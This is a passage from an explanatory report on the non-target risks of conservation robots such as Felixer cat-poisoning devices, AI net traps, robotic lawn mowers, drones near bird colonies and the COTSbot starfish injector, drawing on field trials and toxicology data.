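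Mardi Reardon-Smith, an anthropologist at Monash University, studies the rangers and ecologists who use Felixers. In *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025), she writes that practitioners began to notice wrong firings after they moved the devices out of the desert to places such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of far north Queensland. The devices had fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. She does not say how often the devices fired or how often animals passed them, and she does not match each animal to a place. Her account is good evidence that these errors happened, but it cannot show whether they were common.

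It is also consistent with the clean result on Kangaroo Island. A six-week trial on one farm samples only the animals that cross the farm's tracks in that time. Koalas spend most of their time in trees, and lambs are small enough to fit the rule for only part of the year, so a short trial could easily miss both.

Wetter country is not always riskier. The Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions' *Felixer trials in the southern jarrah forest* (2023) reports that a three-year trial in Western Australian forest found no significant risk to non-target animals. The risk depends on the particular animals and ground at a site, and a broad label such as "forest" is a poor guide to them.

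### Ruts, mud and weak sunlight

The lasers sit at fixed heights above the device's base, so they measure an animal correctly only if it walks on ground level with the base. An ordinary wheel rut is deep enough to put the track in front of the device 50 millimetres too high or too low. If the track is too high by that amount, an animal 200 millimetres tall reaches the side beams, which should pass over it, and a belly only 30 millimetres off the ground clears the bottom beam. If the track is too low, an animal half a metre tall can slip under the top beam, and a cat's belly may block the bottom beam and prevent a firing.

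Robley and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the lyrebirds and a wombat, where the ground between the device and the animal was not completely level. The wombat's belly is so low that it should have failed the test for clear space underneath. The bilby in the Strzelecki Desert may be another example, since it passed where staff had dragged the track smooth.

A Felixer needs a clear, level area up to four metres long and two metres wide. In Victoria, the tracks at most sites were too hard and rutted to level, so the team brought in gravel or sand by trailer or tip-truck. Heavy rain on the Bogong High Plains then washed this material away at one device, and its sensors stayed misaligned until staff replaced the gravel or sand. A device can therefore pass every check at installation and be misaligned a week later without anyone noticing.

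Reardon-Smith watched a ranger in the Queensland rainforest scrape damp earth with a shovel until he was satisfied that it was "laser level". The ranger had built an aluminium stand to keep the device steady in the mud, and laid artificial grass underneath because rain kept splashing dirt onto the camera and sensors. Too little sun came through the trees to power the device, so he fitted a larger solar panel and battery. Dirt on a lens or a shift in the ground is more worrying than a flat battery, which only lets cats go by, because it could also make the device shoot at the wrong target.

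### Training the camera for each site

The manufacturer responded to the wrong firings by adding a camera and software that learns from images of cats. According to Robley and colleagues, the software works with the four lasers and estimates ten times a second how likely the animal is to be a target. They also report the manufacturer's claims that the software raises the share of targets recognised from about 45 to 75 per cent and reduces false positives. The figures for false positives are printed in the wrong order, but presumably describe a fall from about 12 to 4 per cent. The report gives no counts for either claim.

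The camera can detect differences in fur, ears and faces that the lasers cannot. But it has a similar problem, because a classifier learns only the distinctions that its training images require. If none of those images shows a bush turkey, training never corrects the software for scoring one highly as a cat. When a bush turkey walks past, the software still has to give it a score, which may be high or low more or less by accident.

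Reardon-Smith reports that practitioners therefore have to retrain the software in each new setting. They generally leave the device in photo-only mode for several months, until it stops mistaking local animals for cats, and then switch it to live mode. Many had expected a finished product. A national parks employee told her that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm."

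The Australian Wildlife Conservancy, a charity that helped to develop the camera on Kangaroo Island, presents the same process as an advantage because users anywhere in the country can now refine the device for the species in their own region. It says the rate of non-target detections is "almost zero" but gives no counts. Even if that is accurate, it applies to software trained for and tested among certain species, so a manager elsewhere needs a new figure. Local training can also miss animals. If an animal stays away during the months of photo-only operation, it won't appear in the training images, and any errors the software would make in identifying it will go unnoticed.

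### Classifiers that only sort photographs

Classifiers that only sort wildlife photographs have the same problem. In 2023, staff at The Quoin, a property in the Tasmanian midlands, tried using Wildlife Insights to identify mammals in images from their motion-triggered cameras. Google and several conservation groups had built the platform on one of the world's largest collections of such images. The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* reports that the platform did not recognise Tasmanian devils or quolls, and did not account for Tasmania having only one species each of kangaroo, wallaby and deer. People had to identify about 70 per cent of the images.

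In 2025 the staff switched to a classifier that Barry Brook's team at the University of Tasmania had trained on 2.5 million images. It covers all the island's non-flying land mammals and more than 50 birds, and the staff have found it works well. This is one landholder's experience. The Quoin did not run the two systems on the same images, and Wildlife Insights has improved since 2023. But the experience agrees with what Felixer users report. The amount of training data mattered less than whether it included the local animals.

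The Quoin's system also shows how developers can limit the effect of a new background. A first program finds the animal and crops the picture to it, so that the species classifier receives little of the landscape. Otherwise the classifier may learn to associate a species with the clearing where most of that species' training pictures were taken. The method fails when the first program selects something that is not an animal. At The Quoin, the software identified a tussock of grass as an echidna and a burnt stick as a raven. A fixed camera may photograph the same tussock every time the wind blows, so the staff wrote software to remove such false detections. A Felixer that repeatedly mistook the same bush for a cat would use up its poison before anyone could write a similar fix.

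Newer software has narrowed the gap for common animals more than for rare ones. According to The Quoin, a May 2026 study in the *Journal of Applied Ecology* compared a fully automated process with one that relied on human experts. Their results agreed by 85 to 90 per cent. The automated process missed some rarer species, labelled mountain goats as domestic goats, and reported grizzly bears in parts of Washington State where nobody has seen one for decades.

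A user can prevent errors like the grizzly bears by giving the software a list of species that do not occur locally, as The Quoin's staff do with penguins and seals. But the software then cannot identify an excluded animal that does turn up. The Quoin has not yet confirmed any eastern bettongs on its land, while one of its cameras recorded 128 sequences of pademelons in the latest survey. If the software labelled a bettong as another pademelon, the survey could lose its most important record. A lethal robot has the simpler task of recognising that an animal is not a cat, but it too has the fewest training images for rare species.

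Underwater robots face the problem too. COTSbot's best-known accuracy figure came from the laboratory, and a real reef was a different setting even though the target species was the same.

### Devils and the AI camera

Rickards and colleagues recommended in 2022 that developers test the planned AI camera on devils. There is reason for optimism, because the Tasmanian classifier at The Quoin identifies devils and wombats, the two mammals that the laser rule handled worst in Tasmania, with more confidence than many other animals. Photographs evidently contain enough information to recognise a devil. But that classifier processes stored images on an ordinary computer, while a Felixer has only a fraction of a second before the animal is gone. The AI Felixers in the Strzelecki Desert fired at no non-targets, but no devils live there, so that result is not evidence of how the camera would handle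 them.

A project to fill the gap began in 2024 and is due to end in 2026. Cradle Coast Authority's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat* describes training the software to recognise devils at Woolnorth, in north-west Tasmania, and on Maria Island. The project page gives no error rates. The authority hopes the work will lead to the removal of restrictions that keep Felixers off the Tasmanian mainland.

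The head of the responsible state department explained those restrictions to parliament, in an exchange reproduced in the Tasmanian Greens' *Primary Industries*. He said managers may use the devices only on offshore islands without species that could be mistaken for a cat, such as devils, wombats and spotted-tailed quolls. He also said the software improves with every detection, but this is probably true only if somebody labels the new images correctly.

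Including quolls on his list makes more sense with a camera involved than with the lasers alone, which made one error in 507 passes. Staff at The Quoin find that a dark or blurred shape in a still photograph could be a cat, a spotted-tailed quoll or a brush-tailed possum, and that they need to see it walk to be sure. The lasers respond to differences in how the animals walk. Quolls should remain safe if the Felixer fires only when both the lasers and the camera indicate a cat. But if a high score from the camera can outweigh the lasers, quolls could lose the protection their gait has given them, so a trial of the new model on devils would need to retest quolls too.

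## From a wrong decision to a harmed animal

A robot that mistakes a non-target for its target does not necessarily hurt it. The poison may miss, the animal may never swallow it, or the dose may be too small to do damage. The harm to expect from a deployment is the product of four terms:

expected harm = N × f × h × k

As before, N is the number of non-target passes and f is the false positive rate. The new terms are h, the chance that the action reaches the animal once the robot has decided to act, and k, the chance that the action then injures or kills it. The terms differ between species, so a manager would have to repeat the calculation for each species at the site and add the results.

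The robot's records supply the first two terms, even in photo-only mode, but they can't show what a shot would have done. Measuring h and k requires firing at live animals and observing what happens to them.

### After the Felixer fires

Pedler and colleagues fitted cats in the Strzelecki Desert with satellite collars that sent an email if the animal lay still for more than 12 hours. Staff then went to the carcass and looked for the pink-dyed gel. If they saw none, a laboratory tested the stomach and liver for the poison 1080.

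The Felixers fired at collared cats nine times, and the cat died after six of those shots. Two other shots fell short, one because a mechanical fault released the firing spring too slowly and one because a software fault delayed the shot by 60 milliseconds. The team could not explain why the cat survived the remaining shot, so h was six or seven in nine, depending on whether the gel reached that cat. In earlier pen trials, six of seven cats died. In the South Australian paddock trial, Moseby and colleagues classed 16 cats as shot, and their cameras never recorded any of them again, but each cartridge then held 12 milligrams of 1080 and now holds 8.

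The people who service the device also affect h. In the main part of the Strzelecki trial, the device fired at cats 190 times, and Pedler and colleagues know of 24 firings that the cat survived. In 18 of those 24, staff had not loaded enough cartridges, so the device made a loud noise and expelled nothing.

These results are limited evidence about other species, which may differ from cats in height and in how much they groom. Pedler and colleagues do not report tracking the kangaroos and the bilby that the devices shot by mistake. Based on these species' high tolerance of 1080, they conclude that the dose probably did not harm the animals.

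### The dose in one cartridge

A poison's LD50 is the dose, per kilogram of body weight, that kills half the animals that receive it. McIlroy (1982), in *The Sensitivity of Australian Animals to 1080 Poison. III*, estimated the LD50 of 1080 for a range of plant-eating mammals. He gave groups of three or five animals measured oral doses, each about a quarter larger than the one below it, and watched the animals for a week.

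Dividing the 8 milligrams in a cartridge by a species' LD50 gives the body weight at which one full cartridge equals the LD50. A lighter animal that swallows all the gel receives more than the LD50. For cats, with an LD50 of 0.4 milligrams per kilogram, that weight is 20 kilograms, so a feral cat of about 4 kilograms reaches the LD50 by swallowing a fifth of the gel.

Rickards and colleagues compared dose and body weight in this way for the three native species that their Felixers misidentified in more than 5 per cent of passes. Their LD50 figures give these weights:

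| Animal | LD50 (mg per kg) | Weight at which one cartridge equals the LD50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 4.2 | 1.9 kg |
| Common wombat | 1.5 | 5.3 kg |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 0.29 | 27.6 kg |

Devils are fairly safe from a single shot. According to Rickards and colleagues, young that still depend on their mothers weigh less than about 2.5 kilograms, so almost any devil out on its own is too heavy for one cartridge to reach the LD50. A 5-kilogram devil would need more than two and a half cartridges to reach it. By contrast, one cartridge could kill an eastern grey kangaroo of ordinary size.

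The wombat figure is probably wrong. McIlroy measured an LD50 of 0.19 milligrams per kilogram for common wombats, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.24, and the Government of South Australia's *Relative susceptibilities of non target species from 1080* lists 0.2. The higher value of 1.5 appears in a table in *1080 Poison*, by the Department of Natural Resources and Environment Tasmania, but the table gives no source for it. Rickards and colleagues cite an earlier version of that document. Some Australian animals have evolved a tolerance to 1080 because the plants they eat contain the same chemical. The department knows of no such plants in Tasmania, so there is no obvious reason for wombats there to be eight times as tolerant as the ones McIlroy tested.

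By McIlroy's figure, one cartridge holds the LD50 for a wombat of about 42 kilograms, so a 24-kilogram wombat would reach the LD50 after swallowing a little over half the gel. Deaths in the field also suggest that wombats are sensitive. *Secondary Poisoning Hazards Associated with 1080-treated Carrot-baiting Campaigns against Rabbits* describes a five-day search of a New South Wales forest after a poisoning campaign in 1980. The searchers found seven dead marsupials, four of them common wombats.

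The kangaroo figure is a rough estimate. McIlroy had too few eastern greys to calculate an LD50 and placed it between 0.1 and 0.35 milligrams per kilogram, which puts the weight in the last column between 23 and 80 kilograms. Two of the three kangaroos that received the lowest dose died, but researchers had chased and caught them five times within 48 hours of dosing, and the stress probably contributed.

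Multiplying the terms puts wombats at greater risk than devils, although the error rates alone suggest the opposite. Suppose that 100 adult devils and 100 adult wombats pass live Felixers in Tasmania. At the error rates from the photo-only trial, the devices would fire at about 23 devils and 12 wombats. If each shot hits a different animal and the animals swallow all the gel, most of the 12 wombats would die and most or all of the devils would live. Even if the wombat error rate were 3 per cent, the low end of its plausible range, more wombats than devils would probably die.

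An animal that receives less than the LD50 may still die. For rabbits, McIlroy found that 0.37 milligrams per kilogram killed half and 0.51 killed nine in ten, so deaths rise steeply with dose. A 5-kilogram devil that swallowed one cartridge would receive less than 40 per cent of its LD50 and should survive if its response is similarly steep.

The bilby in the Strzelecki Desert was at more risk. Pedler and colleagues calculate that an average adult would need one and a half cartridges to reach the LD50, so one cartridge holds two-thirds of that dose. If bilbies respond as steeply as rabbits, one cartridge would kill roughly one adult in 20. A young bilby would be in more danger because it weighs less. *The sensitivity of Australian animals to 1080 poison. I* (McIlroy, 1981) also found that very young mammals may be more sensitive for their weight. The red kangaroos in the same trial had a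 far wider safety margin, since a 25-kilogram female would have to swallow ten cartridges.

### Grooming, repeat hits and carcasses

The largest unknown is whether devils, wombats and kangaroos lick the gel off. Rickards and colleagues call for research on this, because without it the dose calculation gives only an upper limit. A shot may do no more than startle a wombat that ignores the gel, but it may well kill one that licks off most of it. Researchers could fire dyed gel without poison at captive animals and measure how much remained on the fur. They would also need to film the animals, since a wombat might wipe the gel off on the wall of its burrow.

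Animals poisoned by mistake would be hard to find. The collared cats died 230 to 700 metres from the Felixer, and the four with usable timing data were motionless within seven hours. The herbivores in McIlroy's study took 3 to 156 hours to die, and all the free-ranging wombats that died did so inside their burrows. Finding no dead wombats near a Felixer would therefore be very weak evidence that none had been poisoned.

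Several shots could kill an animal that would survive one. An LD50 describes a single dose, so it does not show how doses on different nights combine. Rickards and colleagues note that 1080 has probably passed through a mammal within 8 to 24 hours, which suggests that shots a few nights apart add up much less than shots on the same night. Killing a 5-kilogram devil would take three shots in quick succession. If each pass had an independent 23 per cent chance of triggering a shot, three passes in one night would lead to three shots about once in 80 such nights. The passes are not independent, so the real chance is likely to be higher. More devices along the same track would also raise it. The impact of the gel, or even the noise alone, may teach an animal to stay away. After an empty Felixer fired at one collared cat, staff tracked the cat for nine more months, often near the devices, but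 no Felixer photographed it again.

A smaller dose can make an animal ill without killing it. Rickards and colleagues list retching, seizures, lethargy and loss of coordination among the possible effects. The symptoms are brief, but a devil that cannot walk straight for a night may be hit by a car or lose a fight with another devil, and a mother's illness may harm the young in her pouch. A count of poisoned carcasses would not include these losses.

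A shot can harm animals that never passed the robot if they eat the carcass of the cat it killed. All six collared cats that died lay on the surface, where scavengers could reach them. Pedler and colleagues say researchers still need to test how much 1080 remains in and on such carcasses, but the cartridge limits the amount to 8 milligrams per shot. According to the Government of South Australia, the LD50 is about 29 milligrams for a wedge-tailed eagle of typical weight and 1.8 milligrams for a dingo. An eagle could therefore eat a whole poisoned cat and stay well below its LD50, while a dingo could consume its LD50 if a little under a quarter of the poison remained. Domestic dogs are even more sensitive. 1080 also breaks down slowly in a carcass, so the danger lasts longer than it would in a living animal.

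### A few deaths in a small population

The same number of deaths can be trivial for one population and serious for another. Suppose there are two populations of the same species, one of 40 animals and the other of 4,000, and births exceed natural deaths by 5 per cent a year in both. Robots stand throughout the small population's range but only in a corner of the large population's range, and they kill three animals a year in each population.

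In the first year, the loss of three animals reduces the large population's growth from 200 to 197. The small population shrinks by one instead of growing by two. If the robots kept killing three a year, the small population would fall to about 27 after ten years and disappear after a little over 20 years. If the number killed each year fell in proportion to the population, it would still fall to about 31 after ten years. A faster-breeding population could withstand the same loss. For example, a population of 40 that could grow by 20 per cent a year would gain eight animals, so it could lose three and still grow.

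Tasmanian devils are endangered because of a facial tumour disease, so even a risk that looks modest for each animal deserves attention. Managers might switch the Felixers off when the young leave the den to protect the smallest devils, but Rickards and colleagues doubt that timing alone could remove the risk. The disease has led some females to breed in their first season, weeks or months after the older ones, so small young are now present for much more of the year.

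Evidence from poison baiting shows that individual animals can die without their population declining. *The effect on Australian animals of 1080-poisoning campaigns* concludes from field studies that campaigns do not significantly affect populations of common non-target animals, and calls for more work on rare and endangered ones. That work is difficult because surveys of rare animals record only a handful to begin with and can easily miss a decline.

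### Poisons that spare other species

Even if the robot's recognition doesn't improve, a manager can reduce harm by choosing an action that does little to an animal targeted by mistake. This lowers k, and it still works when the classifier fails.

In parts of Australia, 1080 provides some of this protection. The Government of Western Australia's *1080 characteristics and use* gives an LD50 of 47 milligrams per kilogram for western grey kangaroos, about 160 times the figure for eastern greys. A Felixer that misidentified a western grey as a cat would almost certainly do it no serious harm, but the same error could kill an eastern grey. Many native animals are not susceptible to 1080, as Reardon-Smith notes, but the exceptions include wombats, wallabies and kangaroos in the south-east, which are among the animals that Felixers have misidentified.

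IEEE Spectrum made a much stronger claim for the starfish robot in 2015, calling the bile-salt mixture "harmless to everything else on the reef". The article cites no test. The claim could mean either that a correctly injected starfish does not harm the fish that eat it or the animals around it, or that the mixture would not harm another animal that the robot injected by mistake.

Evidence for the first claim would not establish the second, because an injection puts the full dose inside the body, whereas a neighbouring animal meets only what leaks out. The article describes crown-of-thorns starfish dying with ulcers and open sores that expose their organs, and nothing in that description suggests that a different starfish would be unaffected. Researchers would have to test the second claim by injecting other starfish, sea urchins and sea cucumbers, some with the poison and some with plain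 seawater, to separate the effect of the poison from that of the needle. They could test the first by keeping fish and corals with injected starfish and watching for illness. Without results for the species on a particular reef, a manager should treat the harm from a wrong injection as unknown.

The amount of poison on board also limits the damage, to 20 shots for a Felixer and 200 injections for COTSbot. With a smaller load, staff must make more trips, but the robot can take fewer wrong actions before a person next looks at the records.

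### Nets instead of poison

A robot can also take an action that a person can undo, such as trapping an animal. Bush Heritage Australia (2025), a conservation charity, developed the Humane Animal Net Device (HAND) with the companies Timberscope and eVorta. The device uses a thermal camera and image-recognition software to detect feral cats. When it identifies one, metal arms drop a soft net over the animal and the device alerts staff by satellite or 5G. It caught its first feral cat in June 2025 at Naree Reserve in northern New South Wales. The partners were building more than 100 traps for nine trial sites.

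The HAND automates the same four steps as a live Felixer, from finding the animal to acting. But if it makes a mistake, the person who answers the alert can let the animal go. That makes a given false positive rate much easier to accept, if someone arrives in time.

On French Island in Victoria, one of the trial sites, earlier traps without AI regularly caught bandicoots and echidnas, according to Timberscope's co-founder Rod Brindley. The camera should reduce such captures, but Bush Heritage Australia gives no figures for wrong captures or injuries. Outback Magazine's *Caught in the smart net* (2026) describes a small wallaby hopping safely under a trap that then closes on a cat, but this one scene doesn't show how often the trap works as intended.

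Capture itself can harm an animal. Moseby and colleagues note that cage and leghold traps are known to injure non-target animals. A soft net may be gentler, but an animal can still hurt itself struggling, overheat or attract a predator, and a netted mother cannot feed young she has left elsewhere. Most of these dangers grow the longer the animal is trapped. Landscape South Australia's *Wireless trap technology closes the net around Kangaroo Island's feral cats* describes phone alerts on other traps as better for animal welfare because staff can remove animals sooner.

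The alerts should also save thousands of hours of driving to traps and checking them, according to James Smith, an ecologist at Bush Heritage Australia. But if staff stop making routine visits, a trapped animal's survival may depend on a working battery and a satellite connection. If an alert never arrives, a bandicoot caught in a net could die, and more slowly than if a robot had poisoned it. To guard against this, traps could send regular signals that they are working, and staff would visit any trap whose signals stopped.

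Bush Heritage Australia and eVorta are also developing a device that emits high-pitched sounds to keep cats away from nesting sites and gaps in fences without touching them. According to the charity, cats can hear the sounds but most native animals cannot. If the device went off near a native animal that could hear it, the animal would probably move away, but repeatedly driving a bird off its nest could cause it to lose its eggs.

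## Harm done without any mistake of identity

The formula for expected harm covers only the non-target animals that a robot mistakes for its target, so it gives zero when the false positive rate is zero. A robot that never made this mistake could still run over an animal it hadn't detected, frighten birds off their eggs or leave a battery on the seabed. Even if it killed only the animals it was built to kill, other species might multiply or decline once those animals were gone.

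### Lawn mowers and hedgehogs

The best measurements of accidental injury come from robotic lawn mowers, which run with nobody steering them and do not need to identify animals to do their task. European hedgehogs, whose numbers are falling in several western European countries, feed on lawns at night, when some owners leave their mowers running. Researchers have tested what happens when these unattended machines meet wild animals. Such tests are rare, so they are useful evidence even though a garden is not a wilderness. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on how animals fare around self-driving vehicles, drones and other mobile robots, excluding conservation technology, and found that only nine had studied such encounters directly.

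Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 models of robotic mower at the bodies of 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They tested each model 12 times, using carcasses from four weight classes in three positions: back to the mower, belly to the mower, and standing face-on. The mower usually started three metres away so that it could reach full speed. They graded the results from 0, when the mower sensed the hedgehog and turned away without touching it, to 4, when the blades cut the body.

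In all 216 tests, no mower detected a hedgehog carcass without touching it, even if the model had cameras or ultrasonic sensors. No model detected the smallest animals, dependent young weighing less than 200 grams, though some of these were so small that the mower passed over them without visible injury. With larger carcasses, some mowers nudged the body and turned away, while others drove over it. The worst injuries included severed legs, disembowelment and a partial decapitation, but some models consistently caused no damage.

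These tests could overstate the danger, because a dead hedgehog cannot run away. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) therefore placed 50 live hedgehogs in front of a mower with its blades removed. The mower approached at 38 centimetres a second, and the researchers stopped it a metre from the first ten animals and half a metre from the rest. According to Cosmos, the hedgehogs ran away in only 15 per cent of cases. The most common response, at 43 per cent, was to stand still with the snout tucked in.

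The handler had placed every hedgehog in that tucked posture, so the 43 per cent partly reflects animals that stayed as they were put. The hedgehogs were also inside a narrow fence with a person beside them, and 35 of the 50 were hand-reared orphans, so wild hedgehogs on an open lawn might flee more often. The experiment could not show what a hedgehog does once the mower is within half a metre, a distance the mower would cover in little more than a second. Still, the results make it hard to argue that hedgehogs will get out of the way.

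In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 mower models, some of them new, on hedgehog carcasses of 250 to 600 grams in up to six positions. Once, a mower turned away without touching the carcass, but it drove over the carcass when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that it had sensed the camera behind the hedgehog the first time. Newer models generally did less harm than older ones. The risk of injury was highest for hedgehogs about seven centimetres tall and lower for taller ones.

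The two rounds of tests gave different results on which features make a mower safer. In 2021, mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something hard, did significantly less damage than mowers with fixed blades. Front-wheel drive and skid plates also appeared to help. But that analysis treated all the tests as independent, although each machine contributed 12 of them, so one well-designed mower could make all its features look protective. In the later analysis, which allowed for differences between models, no feature clearly mattered. That analysis included only two models with fixed blades, though, so it could easily have missed a real effect. For now, a mower's features are a poor guide to its safety, and each model needs its own test.

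Rasmussen and colleagues propose such a test, with two sizes of crash-test dummy in place of carcasses. The smaller dummy represents a young independent hedgehog and the larger one an adult. The mower would approach each dummy 60 times, 20 times in each of three standing positions. A mower that cut either dummy even once would fail. One that drove over a dummy without cutting it would not fail, but manufacturers could label a mower safe for hedgehogs only if it did no more than nudge or flip the dummies in all 120 trials.

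A mower could earn it and still be dangerous to some hedgehogs. Even if a mower causes no injuries in sixty trials, its true injury rate could still be up to about 5 per cent for hedgehogs of that size. Neither dummy represents the dependent young, which no mower detected in 2021, or a hedgehog curled on its side. The dummies must also behave like real animals under the machine, or manufacturers may adjust their designs to suit the dummies. Hedgehog Street's *Research* (2025) reported that the researchers had 3D-printed dummies but still had to make final adjustments. It also reported that the European Garden Machinery Federation, which represents the manufacturers, would soon introduce a hedgehog test.

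### How many hedgehogs do mowers injure?

Tests on carcasses show that a mower can kill a hedgehog, but not how often this happens. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) covers 370 hedgehogs with cuts, reported by 71 carers over 16 months. Carers had put down 115 of them and another 60 had died in care, which is 47 per cent of all the animals and 59 per cent of those with a known outcome. About 60 per cent had wounds more than 12 hours old when found, so other injured hedgehogs probably died without being found.

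Berger could not tell which tool had caused each cut, so she compared how many freshly cut hedgehogs were found on each day of the week. German noise rules ban most garden machinery on Sundays and at night but allow quiet robotic mowers. If string trimmers and ordinary mowers caused most of the injuries, fewer hedgehogs with fresh cuts should turn up on Sundays. Berger found no such dip, which she takes as a hint that robotic mowers cause many of the cuts. The hint is weak, since the differences between days could be due to chance and people may find more hedgehogs on Sundays because they spend more time in their gardens.

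The reports came through a Facebook group, and many large rescue centres were too busy to take part. Cases rose from 2022 to 2023, but this could reflect more carers joining the group as well as more injuries. A newer count also leaves the cause of injuries unclear, because it combines robotic mowers with edge trimmers. In PETBOOK's *Shocking Images* (2026), Carina Draken, a German rescue worker, said her station had taken in 32 hedgehogs cut by one or the other between January and early May 2026, out of more than 190 patients.

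The uncertainty about numbers matters less for an owner deciding when to mow. Rasmussen and colleagues advise running the machines only in daylight and checking the lawn first, which reduces encounters with hedgehogs even if the mower can't recognise them. A robot in remote bush or on a reef at night lacks this safeguard because nobody is there to check the ground ahead of it.

### Drones and nesting birds

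A drone can harm animals without touching them. For *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* (2025), Velilla, Hijner and colleagues flew two drones, weighing 595 grams and 3.8 kilograms, towards ten bird colonies in the Dutch Wadden Sea at heights of 5 to 50 metres. They first watched the colonies undisturbed and found that, on average, fewer than 9 per cent of the birds were in the air, so they counted a flight as a disturbance if it put more than 10 per cent into the air.

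Of 1,492 drone flights, 7.4 per cent, or about 110, caused a disturbance. The distance at which birds took off varied widely. Sandwich terns and common terns sometimes reacted at more than 170 metres from the drone, and black-headed gulls at more than 160 metres. For herring gulls and lesser black-backed gulls, the distance was over 60 metres, while great cormorants and spoonbills let the drone come within about five metres.

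The 7.4 per cent figure averages tolerant species with nervous ones and low flights with high ones, so a pilot should not expect the same risk at a given colony. After a disturbance, the team also made only higher flights, at least until the birds had tolerated those, which reduced the number of flights most likely to scare them. A bird that stays on its nest may still be stressed, but the study did not measure this.

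Velilla and colleagues recommend flying drones at 50 metres or higher whenever possible. In *Response of colonial Peruvian guano birds to flying UAVs*, no cormorant, pelican or booby reacted to a drone more than 50 metres above the colony. But *Sociability strongly affects the behavioural responses of wild guanacos to drones* estimates that about 40 per cent of guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, would react to a drone even at 200 metres, before it passed over them. A height that is safe for one species can therefore be far too low for another.

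Several drones together may disturb wildlife more than one does. *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise* describes flights at about 60 metres in which a single drone caused brief alertness at most, while a pair scored four times as high on the study's disturbance scale. The sample was very small, and the single-drone flights always went from low to high, so the animals may have grown used to the noise by the time the drone reached 60 metres. If the difference is real, a minimum height based on one drone would not protect animals from several.

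People controlled the flights in the Wadden Sea. An autonomous drone could keep its distance more consistently than a person if someone had measured the right distance for the species and mapped the colony. But if birds took off earlier than expected, the drone would keep flying towards them unless it could detect the reaction and turn back.

### The terns of Bolsa Chica

The clearest case of a drone emptying a colony happened in May 2021, when one crashed on a nesting island at the Bolsa Chica Ecological Reserve in southern California. About 3,000 elegant terns had just begun to incubate their eggs there, and they left and did not return. Audubon reports about 1,500 abandoned nests, each with one or two eggs. Wigglesworth (2021), in *A generation of seabirds was wiped out by a drone*, reports 1,500 to 2,000 eggs, none of them viable.

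By all accounts a person was flying the drone, although drones are illegal at the reserve. The Wildlife Society attributes the crash to an operator, and KCBX carried a radio report that the authorities were looking for the pilot. Nobody had identified the pilot when Audubon reported on the case, and some of the reserve's volunteers suspected a hobbyist who did not know the rules. The crash shows how much damage one drone failure can do in a place like this reserve, but because a person was flying, it is not evidence that autonomous drones fail more often than piloted ones.

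The terns' behaviour explains why the damage was so large. Elegant terns nest packed together for protection, with up to 15 nests in three square feet of sand, and follow the group when some of its members leave. A crash can therefore empty a whole colony, whereas a more solitary species might lose only a few nests. The birds may have made up some of the loss by nesting again, because it was early in the season. About 14,750 new pairs settled at San Diego Bay from 26 May, and the refuge manager there thought it very possible that some had come from Bolsa Chica. The eggs were lost, but Wigglesworth's headline about a lost generation may overstate the effect on that year's young.

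An official app that shows American pilots where they may fly marked the reserve as open airspace. Route planning based on the same data would not have steered an autonomous drone away from the island, however well the drone recognised terns.

### Underwater vehicles and lost machines

Much less is known about disturbance under water. *Bioinspired robots can foster nature conservation*, an article that argues for robots modelled on animals, warns that propeller-driven vehicles can stir up sediment from the seabed and trap small organisms in their wake. The mechanism is plausible, and the article cites earlier work for it, but it does not give the number of organisms affected or the area of seabed disturbed, so the effect cannot be compared with the findings of the drone studies.

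COTSbot, a robot built to inject starfish, can damage coral even when it identifies its target correctly. Its camera worked best 1.1 metres above the coral, but its injector reached down only 0.9 metres. Matthew Dunbabin told ASME that a robot travelling at 0.9 metres all the time would have a big chance of hitting coral and getting stuck. The team therefore programmed it to travel at 1.1 metres and to drop, inject and rise again in about five seconds. The needle can also lodge in the coral if the robot misses a starfish wedged deep in a crevice, and a diver then has to pull it out. A safe robot must therefore leave alone some starfish that it has correctly identified.

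Some robots will be lost, and any electric robot will leave behind a battery and circuit boards. COTSbot could also leave up to two litres of poison. Dunbabin's team hoped to reduce the price of its successor, RangerBot, to between $5,000 and $10,000. A lower price allows a larger fleet but weakens the financial reason to search for a missing robot. If 200 vehicles each made 100 trips a year and one trip in 2,000 ended in a loss, the fleet would leave ten robots on the reef every year. This loss rate is hypothetical because none of these sources reports a measured one.

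A Felixer is harder to lose because it stands in a known place, but a flood or fire could still destroy one when it is fully loaded, with 160 milligrams of the poison 1080 in its 20 cartridges. Small robots in a swarm are much easier to lose, and their operators may never find them all. Engineers can already make robot bodies from materials that decay, and they have made some progress on electronics that do the same. Batteries are the main obstacle to making the whole robot decay. Microbial fuel cells, which draw power from living bacteria, might replace them, but they produce little power and need liquid food.

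### Removing a native starfish

A robot can also cause harm by removing an animal, because the animal no longer eats what it used to. According to ASME, the crown-of-thorns starfish, which is native to the Great Barrier Reef, holds back fast-growing corals and gives slower ones room to grow. If so, a reef with no starfish could end up with fewer kinds of coral than a reef with a few. The article cites no experiment for this benefit, so the possible loss of coral diversity is better treated as a reason for caution than as an established harm of culling.

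The damage from outbreaks is much better known. According to the same article, starfish account for about 40 per cent of the coral lost from the reef over three decades. A density of about one starfish per hectare is harmless, according to the article, but 15 per hectare is unsustainable. Whether a robot should kill a starfish therefore depends on how many others are nearby, which an image of a single animal can't show. A robot programmed to inject every starfish it recognises would continue past the harmless density until there were none left or it ran out of poison.

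To stop culling at one starfish per hectare, the robot would need to estimate density from both the number of starfish it detects and the share it normally detects. If it detected four starfish in two hectares but normally detects only half of those present, the true density would be about four per hectare rather than two. The share it detects can also change with the terrain, because starfish hide in crevices, and if the robot assumed the wrong share, it would stop too early or too late. This is mostly a problem for the future, since divers still do the culling.

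### Two islands that lost their cats

When a top predator disappears, the smaller predators it ate or drove away can increase and kill more of their own prey. Ecologists call this mesopredator release. Grazing animals can increase in the same way and strip the vegetation. This is a kind of trophic cascade, in which a change at one level of a food chain passes down to the levels below. The best-known examples involving feral cats come from two islands where people, not robots, removed the cats.

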